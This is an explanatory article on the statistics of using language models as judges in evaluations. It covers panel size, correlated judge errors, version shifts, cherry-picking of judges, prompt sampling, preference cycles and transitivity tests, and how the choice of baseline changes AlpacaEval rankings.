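Rotating judges across prompts recovers the average opinion of the chosen panel. Its formula treats the panel as the entire population, so the judge variance disappears once every member has taken part equally. If the five judges are a sample from a larger population, a fifth of the judge variance remains. Any bias that all five share remains in either case. With only one judge per prompt, rotation provides no data on how often judges agree, so the evaluator should have the whole panel judge some of the prompts.

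Rankings don't always change with the judge. When the same five models acted as therapists in simulated mental health conversations, four of the five judges ranked them identically. *Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark for personalised assistants, found that changing the judge affected absolute scores more than its main ranking. That stability probably comes partly from the unanswerable questions, which were scored by keyword matching regardless of the judge. The ranking on answerable questions alone was more sensitive to the judge.

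### New versions and different instructions

A judge can also change because its developer releases a new version. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared eight judges, four Qwen3 models of increasing size and four successive MiniMax releases, on four sets of human-labelled answers. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions, only two showed a significant improvement after correction for multiple tests, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next. No MiniMax release differed detectably in accuracy from the one before it, and no judge was best on all four datasets.

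Judges with similar accuracy can still give different verdicts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three judges score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though its written comments were still specific to each proposal. Switching versions replaced between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. Some of this change would occur even if the same version scored the proposals again, because the judges' output was partly random.

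A uniform shift in leniency between versions of a judge is harmless if the same version scores both the ensemble and the baseline. It distorts the comparison when a researcher scores a new ensemble with the current version but uses the baseline's published score from an older version. Changes in the order of answers can affect the result even when both systems are scored together.

Zhang and Yang suggest checking a new version with about 200 calls on a fixed set of examples, including some of known quality. If the scores bunch together, researchers should not use the new version. If the order changes by more than repeated scoring would explain, they should rescore everything. If only the average moves, they can adjust for the shift.

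The instructions to the judge also matter, since rewording them partly restored Mistral's spread of scores. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) used all 120 combinations of ten judge models, four rating scales and three levels of detail in the instructions to rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences. The judges' average ratings typically differed from people's by only 0.11 points on a 7-point scale.

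Vaugrante and Hagendorff's results only partly support their conclusion that the choice of model is the main source of variation. Changing the model was more likely than any other change to turn overrating into underrating or the reverse. For toxicity, though, changing the scale moved the average rating by 0.19 points, compared with 0.15 for changing the model, largely because judges gave high ratings on a scale from −3 to 3.

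They also had the judges mark answers to difficult exam questions against a key. Average accuracy was 96.5%, which is probably too high because the verdicts treated as correct came mostly from the judges' own consensus. On questions where nearly all designs agreed, every mistake by GPT-5.5 was too harsh and every mistake by Gemini 3.7 Flash was too lenient. In a comparison of ensembles, a lenient judge like Gemini would favour the system that makes more plausible mistakes.

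### How many judges a panel is worth

Averaging the ratings of three different judges reduced the average deviation from human ratings by 35% to 37%. If the judges' errors were unrelated and had no shared bias, the reduction would be about 42%. The difference depends on how strongly their errors are correlated.

Suppose n judges have errors of equal variance, with a correlation of r between each pair. The variance of their average error is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of one judge, so the panel is worth

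n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 count as 5/3, or 1.67. The effective number can never exceed 1/r, so with this correlation even a thousand judges would count as fewer than two.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated among nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 examples that 100 people had labelled. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. The majority vote was 72% accurate, compared with 94% in a simulation where the judges kept their individual error rates but voted independently. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

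Ambiguous examples could explain some of the correlation, just as noisy votes might explain some of it in Han and Kim. But on examples where at least 80% of people gave the same label, the effective number rose only to 2.67. Using judges from different families made little difference. Pairs from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for other pairs, and the three highest correlations were between models from different companies.

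The case for diverse panels comes from *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024). Across six datasets, its panel of smaller models from different families did better than a single large judge, showed less bias towards its members' own answers and cost less than a seventh as much. Later studies used a harder test, comparing each panel with its best member.

| Test | Measure | Panel | Best single judge |
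|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs from MNLI | Accuracy | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, sentence pairs from SNLI | Accuracy | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, choosing the likelier explanation | Accuracy | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Kohli, choosing the better answer | Accuracy | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Han and Kim, ranking nine systems | Tau with human ranking | 0.778 | 0.889 |

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found much the same when judges marked answers against criteria. None of its panels reliably beat the most accurate single judge. In 82 of 83 cases where a cheaper type of judge was confidently wrong, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer.

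These results are consistent with the original case for panels, because researchers can identify the best judge only if they have human labels. Without labels, they may pick a poor judge, and a panel protects them from that. In Han and Kim's study, the five judges had an average tau of 0.66, below the panel's 0.78. Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on the MNLI sentence pairs, below the panel's 72.0%. A panel is therefore a sensible default when no labels exist. With a few hundred labelled examples, it may be better to use them to choose the best judge and then exclude them from the final comparison.

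Labels can also improve the panel. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that their 32 judges together were worth only about two independent votes. For smaller panels, they started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two with less accurate judges that made different errors. This raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. They chose the replacements using the correct labels, so the method cannot be used without them.

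Sampling the same judge several times adds even less. Yang and colleagues, who studied the judge upgrades, found that a majority vote over five verdicts per question raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. Debate among judges can make a panel worse. Ma and colleagues found that it made judges more sensitive to an answer's length and to a statement that most people preferred that answer. A separate model that read the judges' independent verdicts and wrote its own was less affected.

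### Weighting the judges

Judges on a panel don't have to count equally. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add a number γ to the Bradley–Terry model for each judge:

P(judge prefers A to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−γ(a − b))).

A judge's γ measures how strongly its choices depend on differences in quality, and a judge with γ near zero chooses almost at random. If system A's strength is 1 higher than system B's, a judge with γ = 2 prefers A 88% of the time and a judge with γ = 0.2 prefers it 55% of the time. The fitting method estimates the systems' strengths and the judges' γ values together, without human labels.

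In simulations that followed this model, weighting the judges equally produced confidence intervals that missed the true strengths too often. The problem grew with the number of comparisons, because the intervals narrowed while the bias in the estimates remained. On data from Chatbot Arena, weighting the judges unequally raised the rank correlation with human votes from 0.970 to 0.996 and moved GPT-4 from third place to first.

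The method gives more weight to judges that agree with the ranking derived from the panel's own verdicts. If most judges share a bias, a judge without it may get a low weight. Xu and colleagues note that their model assumes judges' errors are independent. Kohli's results make that assumption doubtful.

The model is also poorly suited to comparing one ensemble with one baseline. Applied to the three win rates from Maryanskyy and colleagues, it gives a combined win rate of 0.75 and γ values of 2.8 for Sonnet, 1.0 for GPT-5-mini and 0.35 for DeepSeek. The low γ implies that DeepSeek is insensitive to quality, but DeepSeek may instead be sensitive to quality and have found little advantage in the ensemble. Two systems don't provide enough data to distinguish these explanations.

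### Reporting only the favourable judge

A researcher who tries several judges and reports only the most favourable one will produce false findings much more often than the stated significance level. Suppose an ensemble is no better than its baseline, so its average win rate over all possible judges is 0.5. Each judge compares the two systems on 400 prompts, with no ties. The standard error is 0.025, so a win rate above 0.549 counts as significant.

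A judge with no preference between the systems has a 2.5% chance of producing such a result. But judges do have preferences, and the last column assumes that these make their underlying win rates vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, much smaller than the 0.182 in the experiment by Maryanskyy and colleagues. For simplicity, it also assumes that the judges' results are independent.

| Judges tried | Chance of a false win, judges without preferences | Chance of a false win, judges with preferences |
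|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 19% |
| 3 | 7% | 47% |
| 5 | 12% | 65% |

With five judges that have preferences, the highest win rate averages about 0.565. A reader who sees only that figure has no reason to suspect a problem. A standard correction for multiple tests would fix the middle column but not the last one, because it accounts only for chance differences between verdicts.

If the researcher chooses the judge before seeing any results, the risk in this example falls from 65% to 19%, because they can't pick a judge for favouring the ensemble. The remaining risk comes from generalising from one judge to all judges. If the researcher claims only that this judge prefers the ensemble, the original 2.5% is correct, since a consistent preference for the ensemble by that judge is enough to make the claim true.

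Researchers should choose the judge's version, instructions, rating scale and rule for ties in advance, as well as the judge itself, because they can try several options for each. Han and Kim froze their instructions, their rule for combining verdicts and their analysis code before collecting the main results. They later dropped a judge for practical reasons, and disclosing the change let readers check whether it mattered. Researchers who have already tried several judges should report the results from all of them, as Maryanskyy and colleagues did.

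### Prompts as a sample

If the claim is about prompts that nobody has tested yet, the uncertainty has to include the chance of drawing different ones. Repeated comparisons on the same prompt are not independent, and the formula for panels applies to them too. Suppose an evaluator compares two systems six times on each of 42 prompts, and results on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.6. The 252 comparisons are then worth

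252/(1 + 5 × 0.6) = 63

independent ones. Near parity, the standard error is 0.063 instead of 0.031. A win rate of 0.57 looks significant with the smaller figure but is well within chance variation with the larger one.

A simple way to calculate the interval correctly is to resample whole prompts. The evaluator draws 42 prompts at random from the original 42, allowing repeats, keeps all the verdicts for each, and recalculates the win rate. After a thousand or more repetitions, the spread of the win rates gives the interval. Han and Kim resampled in this way, keeping each comparison's human vote together with all the judges' verdicts. Evaluators can also resample judges, but with only three, it's more informative to report the win rate under each judge separately.

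Extra prompts usually reduce uncertainty more than extra answers to the same prompts. With the variances Zhu and colleagues estimated for Llama 3.3 70B, and leaving aside the judge's leniency, the average score has a variance of 0.028 for one answer to each of 80 prompts and 0.127 for ten answers to each of eight prompts. Small advantages take many prompts to detect. An 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 0.55 requires about 780 prompts if the judge declares no ties.

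Even a large sample of prompts represents only the source it came from. Suppose an ensemble wins 70% of comparisons on policy questions and 45% on programming. Its win rate is 57.5% on a test with equal numbers of each, but would be 50% for a company whose requests are 80% programming and 20% policy. Publishing win rates by category lets readers recalculate the result for their own mix. The data from Maryanskyy and colleagues provide some evidence about new tasks in their seven categories but very little about tasks in other categories.

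Han and Kim narrowed the population further by filtering 135,634 comparisons down to 65,636, removing longer conversations, very long texts and votes that favoured neither answer. Their results therefore apply to single requests where the user had a preference. Such prompts would be a poor sample for an ensemble meant to write long reports or hold extended conversations.

A conclusion reached with prompts in one language may not hold in another, and a judge may be less reliable there. Of Han and Kim's 4,000 comparisons, 2,156 were in English, 1,471 were in other languages, and the rest had no identified language. Each judge agreed with the human ranking about as well in English as in the other languages combined. Haiku's tau was 0.94 in English and 0.89 in the other languages, while Luna's was 0.11 and 0.17. But combining the other languages could hide a judge's poor performance in one of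 them, and all the judges received their instructions in English. Researchers who want to claim that an ensemble is better in Korean or Swahili need enough prompts in that language to estimate a separate win rate, and some human votes to check that the judge can assess answers in it.

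## How pairwise preferences can form cycles

Counting verdicts is enough to compare an ensemble with a single baseline, but pairwise verdicts among three or more systems can form a cycle. A judge may prefer the ensemble to the baseline and the baseline to a rival ensemble, yet prefer the rival to the first ensemble. No ranking agrees with all three verdicts. Such a cycle can come from combining several sensible rankings, from a judge whose criteria change between pairs, or from chance.

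### Degrees of consistency

A judge's verdicts are transitive if, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Three answers make three pairs, so without ties there are eight possible sets of verdicts. Six of them match the six possible rankings. The other two are cycles, in which the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, or the reverse of each. Ties allow further contradictions, such as calling A equal to B and B equal to C but preferring A to C. This may be understandable, because two differences too small for the judge to notice can add up to one that it does notice.

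A judge may give different answers to the same question, and a win rate combines many prompts, so researchers also define transitivity for probabilities. Suppose that A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The Bradley–Terry model goes further and predicts exactly how often A beats C. Differences in strength add up under the model, so the odds that A beats C equal the odds that A beats B multiplied by the odds that B beats C.

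For example, if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds are 2.33 and 1.5. Their product is 3.5, so A should beat C about 78% of the time (3.5/4.5). The table shows the results for lower values.

| P(A beats C) | Weak transitivity | Strong transitivity | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| 0.72 | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| 0.60 | Holds | Fails | Fails |
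| 0.45 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Only the last row shows a cycle. In the two rows above it, the order is still A, B, C, but no set of strengths reproduces all three win rates.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes a way to split comparisons into a part that fits a ranking and a circular part. For three systems, one version adds the log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A, which sum to zero under Bradley–Terry. In the row with 0.60, the log odds are 0.85, 0.41 and −0.41. Their sum is 0.85, so the circular part of each comparison is a third of that, 0.28. Subtracting it leaves win probabilities of 0.64 for A over B, 0.53 for B over C and 0.67 for A over C, which fit the model.

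### Combining consistent rankings

Suppose a judge ranks three answers on three criteria.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Completeness | B | C | A |
| Clarity | C | A | B |

If the majority of criteria decides each pair, A beats B (on accuracy and clarity), B beats C (on accuracy and completeness), and C beats A (on completeness and clarity). Each criterion gives a consistent ranking, but the majority verdicts form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox of voting in 1785. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) point out in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that Ramon Llull had noticed the problem in thirteenth-century writings on church elections.

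The rows of the table could also be three judges on a panel. Each judge would be consistent, but the panel's majority preferences would still form a cycle. If the rows were three equally common kinds of prompt, each system would beat the next in the cycle with a win rate of two-thirds. Three ensembles with different strengths can therefore form a cycle even if the judge never contradicts itself on any single prompt.

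The paradox can also arise when one person weighs several criteria, because each criterion can act like a vote. May (1954) argued in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* that utility theory, which requires transitivity, cannot describe people's preferences even approximately in many economic situations. A language-model judge can produce cycles in the same way if it decides by a majority of criteria, as in the five-criterion method that Yang and colleagues used to reduce self-preference. Adding up scores for the criteria avoids cycles, because totals can always be ranked.

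*Beyond Arrow* (2026) looked for such cycles in the published results of language models on MMLU, a large multi-subject exam. Six measures, including accuracy, running time and length of output, served as voters. Cycles were widespread when measures of accuracy and efficiency were combined. But a subject counted as cyclic if any of the 20 sets of three measures produced a cycle among any three models. Because this rule allows so many chances to find a cycle, the result is weak evidence of how often a typical comparison of three systems would be cyclic.

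### Criteria that change with the pair

A judge can also produce a cycle by following one fixed rule. The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1969 that people sometimes ignore a small difference on the most important criterion and decide by a less important one. Suppose a judge cares most about factual errors but chooses the clearer answer when two answers differ by only one error.

| Answer | Factual errors | Clarity out of 10 |
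|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 9 |
| B | 1 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 5 |

The judge prefers A to B and B to C because the first in each pair is clearer. But A has two more errors than C, a difference too large to ignore, so the judge prefers C to A. This cycle doesn't depend on chance, so the judge would repeat it every time.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, argue that language models do something similar. They call it situational preference when a judge applies different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. Their test, Sage, needs no human labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to a question in both orders, giving 30 verdicts. Sage measures the share of pairs on which the two orders give contradictory verdicts, and the smallest number of verdicts that would have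 to change for all 30 to match some ranking, with ties allowed.

To test for situational preference, Feng and colleagues had the judge write one list of criteria for each question and apply it to every pair. Contradictions between the two orders fell by 16.1%, and the number of changes needed fell by 11.0%. They conclude that judges shift their criteria to an extreme degree, but most of the inconsistency remained even with fixed criteria.

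The second measure also largely repeats the first, because every pair with contradictory verdicts needs at least one change, whatever the ranking. On Sage's harder questions, where one model wrote all six answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself on 25.0% of pairs, or 3.75 pairs per question. It needed 4.08 changes per question, so conflicts between verdicts on different pairs account for only about 0.33 of them. The list of criteria may therefore have made the judge less sensitive to the order of the answers, or less random, without removing any stable cycles.

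### Noise and position bias

Chance alone can produce many cycles. Let p be the probability that a judge prefers A to B, q the probability that it prefers B to C, and r the probability that it prefers C to A. If the three verdicts are independent, the chance of a cycle in either direction is

pqr + (1 − p)(1 − q)(1 − r).

A judge that tosses a coin has p = q = r = 0.5, so 25% of its triples are cyclic. A judge that follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly produces almost as many cycles when the answers are close. With p = q = 0.6, it prefers A to C with probability 0.69, so r is 0.31 and the chance of a cycle is 22%.

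| P(A over B) and P(B over C) | P(A over C) under Bradley–Terry | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 22% |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 15% |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 7.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 2.0% |

Noise can thus explain why earlier studies, as reported in *Can LLMs Rank?*, found more cycles when answers were similar in quality and when judges were weaker. For example, *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo produced cycles on 21% to 23% of prompts, close to the rate expected if it had chosen by coin toss.

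Random verdicts are more likely to form a cycle when there are more answers to compare. Six answers have 720 possible rankings, but a judge can return 32,768 different sets of verdicts on their 15 pairs. A judge that picked each winner at random would rank all six consistently only 2.2% of the time.

An excess of cycles in one direction is not enough to infer truly circular preferences, even though the two directions are equally likely under Bradley–Terry. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) criticises this kind of inference in research on human choices. In the earlier row with P(A beats C) = 0.72, for example, the win probabilities have a clear order and satisfy strong transitivity, yet chance produces the cycle A over B over C over A 11.8% of the time and its reverse only 8.6%.

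Position bias alone can produce a cycle. A judge that always picks the first answer will return a cycle if it sees A before B, B before C and C before A. If the evaluator instead shows every pair in alphabetical order, the same judge will return the consistent ranking A, B, C. The absence of cycles therefore does not prove that a judge can tell good answers from bad ones. Showing each pair in both orders exposes the bias whether or not it produces a cycle. Xu, Ruis and colleagues found that position bias contributed substantially to the cycles in their experiments but did not explain all of them.

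### What would show an intransitive preference

A cycle in single verdicts may be noise, and a cycle in win rates may come from combining consistent rankings. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) makes this argument about human choices, using the example of an academic adviser who lets a student propose two places to meet. The adviser chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. This happens because the adviser teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the place closer to that day's classroom. The choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, although the adviser has a consistent ranking on any given day.

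A better test starts from the fact that any ranking of three options agrees with at least one, and at most two, of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". If someone's choices come from any mixture of rankings, then

1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

Regenwetter and colleagues use an equivalent condition, the triangle inequality. The adviser's probabilities add up to exactly 2, the most that a mixture of rankings allows. A second adviser in the same example chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time, and so chooses C over A 30% of the time. These choices satisfy weak transitivity, but no mixture of rankings can produce them because the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1.

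This test changes the interpretation of Tversky's best-known experiment. Tversky screened 18 volunteers, kept the eight who seemed most prone to cycles, and had each of them choose 20 times between each pair from a set of five gambles. Some participants' majority choices formed cycles, which Tversky took as evidence of intransitive preferences. When Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed the data, only one of the eight violated the triangle inequalities to a statistically significant degree.

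They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. Two of the 54 resulting datasets showed significant violations, both from the same student. At a 5% significance level, chance alone would produce about that many.

The number of cycles was a poor guide to which datasets violated the inequalities. The two datasets with significant violations contained 29 and 46 cyclic triples, while one that was consistent with a mixture of rankings contained 55. Counting cycles can also exaggerate a single odd verdict. A judge that ranks six answers consistently, except that it prefers the third to the first, creates one cyclic triple, but it creates four if the exception is preferring the last to the first.

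Some researchers dispute that human preferences are nearly always transitive. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, describe a review of six replications of Tversky's task. Many people's choices violated weak transitivity, in ways that a model of their decision process predicts. Mixtures of rankings could also produce such violations, but a model that predicts which cycles will appear is better evidence of intransitive preferences than a count of cycles.

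Passing the triangle test does not prove transitivity either. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) gives two examples in which a person compares every pair of three options, A, B and C, in each of 100 rounds. One person follows the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB in 33, 33 and 34 rounds. The other makes cyclic choices in every round, 66 times in one direction and 34 times in the other. Their choice rates for each pair are almost identical, so researchers need to record which choices occur together in a round.

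Birnbaum also recommends asking each question twice in every round to measure how often people make errors. If the error rate is e and the person's real preference does not change within the round, the two answers will differ with probability 2e(1 − e). If e is the same for every pair and the person has a consistent ranking in each round, the chance of a cycle is e(1 − e), half that probability. Someone whose two answers differ 18% of the time should therefore produce cycles in 9% of rounds. A much higher rate would suggest that some real preferences are cyclic.

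This method assumes that a person's preferences last for a whole round. A language model called separately for each comparison carries nothing over from one call to the next. If it used one of the three rotated rankings at random on each call, it would reverse 44% of repeated verdicts and produce cycles 33% of the time. Because 33% is well above half the reversal rate, the method would wrongly identify this mixture of consistent rankings as cyclic.

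For a language-model judge, the triangle inequality is the safer test. The evaluator keeps the prompt and the instructions fixed, asks about each pair many times, half the time in each order, and adds up the three probabilities. A judge that tosses a coin gives a sum of 1.5, and one that follows the rule about factual errors gives 3. Random errors pull the sum towards 1.5 only if they are equally common for every pair. A sum clearly above 2 is therefore strong evidence of a cyclic preference, unless the judge makes many more errors on one pair than on the others.

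The test needs many verdicts. If each of the three probabilities is about 0.7, their sum is about 2.1. With 100 verdicts per pair, the standard error of the sum is about 0.08, so the sum could easily exceed 2 by chance. With 400 per pair, the standard error is about 0.04, and the excess over 2 would be statistically significant.

Choosing the answers deliberately also helps. As *Testing Transitivity* explains, researchers usually start from a rule that would produce a cycle and pick options for which it predicts one. An evaluator who suspects that a judge ignores single errors could write answers like those in the table of errors and clarity, then vary the number of errors to see whether the cycle disappears when the rule predicts it will.

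### Errors or several kinds of quality

Much of the research on language-model judges treats cycles as errors to remove. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) aims to make sets of comparisons more consistent by varying the prompts, and *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes earlier methods that combine probabilities or several judges' rankings. Feng and colleagues give a good argument for this view. If the answers have a correct order, the judge must have made at least as many mistakes as the minimum number of verdicts that would need to change to make the whole set consistent. Across 13 judges, that number had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the judges' error rates on 599 questions with reference labels.

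The argument assumes that a correct order exists. Chawla and colleagues propose instead that a language model contains several consistent rankings and draws on different ones at different times. They had seven open-weight models compare 50 items in each of four sets: jokes, people in moral dilemmas about a runaway car, cities by population, and isotopes by half-life. They presented every pair in both orders and with four wordings of the prompt.

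Chawla and colleagues found larger violations of strong transitivity than a single ranking with independent noise would produce, even when they analysed each wording and order separately. In the moral dilemmas, for example, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Such violations do not establish a cyclic preference, because a mixture of rankings can also produce them.

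Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry rankings. In most cases, the mixture predicted results for held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and half-lives. They acknowledge that they have no independent evidence for the separate rankings, and that noise correlated across comparisons could look similar.

Multiple rankings can reflect a model's confusion rather than different legitimate points of view. City populations have a correct order, but four of the seven models gave answers that took more than one ranking to describe. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. For moral choices and jokes, they suggest that the rankings may instead reflect different values or tastes, and that averaging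 them hides differences that matter to users.

Feng and colleagues had 20 graduate students judge a sample of the harder Sage questions. Making the students' verdicts consistent would have taken 6.5 changes per question, compared with 4.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the full set. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that human judgement is unreliable, but they gave the two orders of each pair to different students, so some contradictions may be disagreements between students who were each consistent.

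If the question is which answer contains fewer mistakes, a cycle is clearly an error, because counts of mistakes can be ranked. If the question is which answer is better, a cycle can mean that the instructions didn't specify how much each criterion counts. Suppose the answers in the table of three criteria get 3 points for best, 2 for middle and 1 for worst on each criterion. With weights of 0.5 for accuracy, 0.3 for completeness and 0.2 for clarity, A wins with 2.2 points to B's 2.1 and C's 1.7. If accuracy and clarity swap weights, C wins with 2.3. Either set of weights removes the cycle, but a lawyer checking a contract and a student new to the subject could reasonably want different ones.

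## What cycles do to rankings and to the choice of an answer

A cycle makes it hard to turn the verdicts into one ranking or one winner. AlpacaEval and similar leaderboards compare every system with the same baseline model and rank them by win rate. This assumes that the system with the higher win rate would also win a direct comparison, which may be false if the judge's preferences are intransitive. An ensemble that picks one of several answers faces a similar problem on every prompt.

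### The AlpacaEval experiment

Xu, Ruis and colleagues tested this assumption on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts with answers from 20 models. Their judges, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, gave a probability that one answer was better than the other. Each judge compared each pair twice in each order, and its preference was the average of the four results.

The study examined four sets of three models. GPT-4 Turbo's judgments violated transitivity on 4.0% of prompts when the models differed widely in ability, and on 8.5% when all three were close in ability. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge, the rate was between 21% and 23% for every set.

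The similarity to the coin-toss rate is a coincidence, because the count includes ties. Xu, Ruis and colleagues treated any preference between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie. Three comparisons then have 27 possible outcomes, and 14 of them violate transitivity, so a judge that picked win, loss or tie at random would violate it 52% of the time. Only two of the 27 outcomes are strict cycles. Without the tie rule, the rates fell to 0.25–2.86% for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.25–1.99% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

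GPT-3.5 Turbo produced very few real cycles, although the order of the answers affected at least one of its three preferences on more than 96% of prompts. Averaging the two orders left most of its preferences close to 0.5. Xu, Ruis and colleagues suggest that other fixed biases, such as a bias towards longer answers, then determined which side of 0.5 they fell on. A judge that always prefers the longer answer never produces a cycle, because it ranks the answers by length.

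They also measured the size of the violations. For each pair, they used the Bradley–Terry model to predict the judge's preference from the other two pairs, then calculated how far the actual preference deviated from the prediction. For GPT-4 Turbo, the average deviation rose from 0.11 to 0.14 as the models being compared became more alike. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it stayed at about 0.26. The published formula averages the deviation over separate calls, so it includes position bias, which probably explains why GPT-3.5 Turbo had a large deviation but few cycles.

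Position bias also accounts for nearly all of GPT-4 Turbo's transitivity violations. When it compared the three closest models, it gave the same verdicts in both orders on 217 prompts, and only one of those prompts produced a violation. The other 588 prompts produced 67 violations.

### Rates with newer judges

Studies of more recent judges report strict cycles at rates from zero to 15%. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, reports 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, found none when six small judges, including GPT-5.4-mini, compared school texts and student essays. They counted a verdict as a tie if it changed with the order of the two texts, so a strict cycle required three verdicts that were each the same in both orders. When they included violations involving ties, the rates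 ranged from 3.6% to 29.3%.

Many prompts can have a cycle even when few triples are cyclic. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare the coherence of eight summaries for each of 30 documents. They found that 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cyclic, but 33% to 50% of documents had at least one cycle. Gupta and Kumar conclude that the average hides a group of documents on which the judge is unreliable.

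The evidence that cycles cluster in particular documents is convincing for only some of the judges. Eight summaries make 56 triples, so if Llama 3.1 70B's cycles had fallen at random at its rate of 0.8%, about 36% of documents would have had at least one, and 33% did. Mistral Small's cycles were more concentrated. At its rate of 4.1%, random cycles would have affected about 90% of documents, but only 50% had any, and in one document 30% of triples were cyclic.

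### How the baseline changes the ranking

Combining verdicts over many prompts removes most cycles. Xu, Ruis and colleagues found none in the 1,140 possible triples of their 20 models when they compared overall win rates. A cycle appeared only when they used a single call per comparison with the answers in random order. In that cycle, Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B.

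The ranking still depended on the baseline. When Xu, Ruis and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. An average of 61% of models held the same position in any two of the rankings. The differences between rankings may nevertheless be small. If the remaining eight or so models had only swapped places with their neighbours, Kendall's tau between the two rankings would still be 0.96.

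Rankings can change with the baseline even if there are no cycles. For every baseline to give the same order, the win rates must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. In one example from the paper, GPT-4 Turbo had a 50% win rate against GPT-4o, but GPT-4 Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time and GPT-4o beat it 68% of the time. With Opus as the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo therefore ranks four percentage points ahead of GPT-4o, although the two tie when compared directly.

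Adding the log odds around the triangle measures the circular part of the results. The log odds are 0 for GPT-4 Turbo over GPT-4o, 0.75 for GPT-4o over Opus, and −0.94 for Opus over GPT-4 Turbo. They add up to −0.19, so each comparison contains a circular part of about −0.06. Removing it leaves win rates of 51.6% for GPT-4 Turbo over GPT-4o (up from 50%), 69.4% for GPT-4o over Opus, and 70.7% for GPT-4 Turbo over Opus, which fit the Bradley–Terry model.

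A fixed baseline doubles the effect of this circular part. Suppose A is stronger than B by d in log odds, C is the baseline, and the circular part is c in the direction A over B, B over C, C over A. Then

direct log odds of A over B = d + c,

log odds of A over C − log odds of B over C = d − 2c.

The circular part shifts the two comparisons with the baseline in opposite directions, so their difference includes it twice. In the example, d is 0.06 and c is −0.06. The direct comparison gives 0, and the comparison through Opus gives 0.19.

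Near an even match, an error of 2c amounts to about 3 percentage points, which is more than the gap between many ensembles. In the tests by Li and colleagues, for instance, only 0.3 points separated the three-layer Mixture-of-Agents from samples from one model. A circular part a tenth as large as the one above would be enough to reverse their order. If the question is which of two ensembles the judge prefers, the judge should compare them directly.

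The example illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence for it. If the three win rates were independent results from 805 prompts, the sum of −0.19 would have a standard error of about 0.13, though the actual error may be smaller because the comparisons share prompts. The three probabilities around the triangle also add up to 1.46, well within the 1 to 2 range that a mixture of consistent rankings allows.

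### Choosing one answer from a cycle

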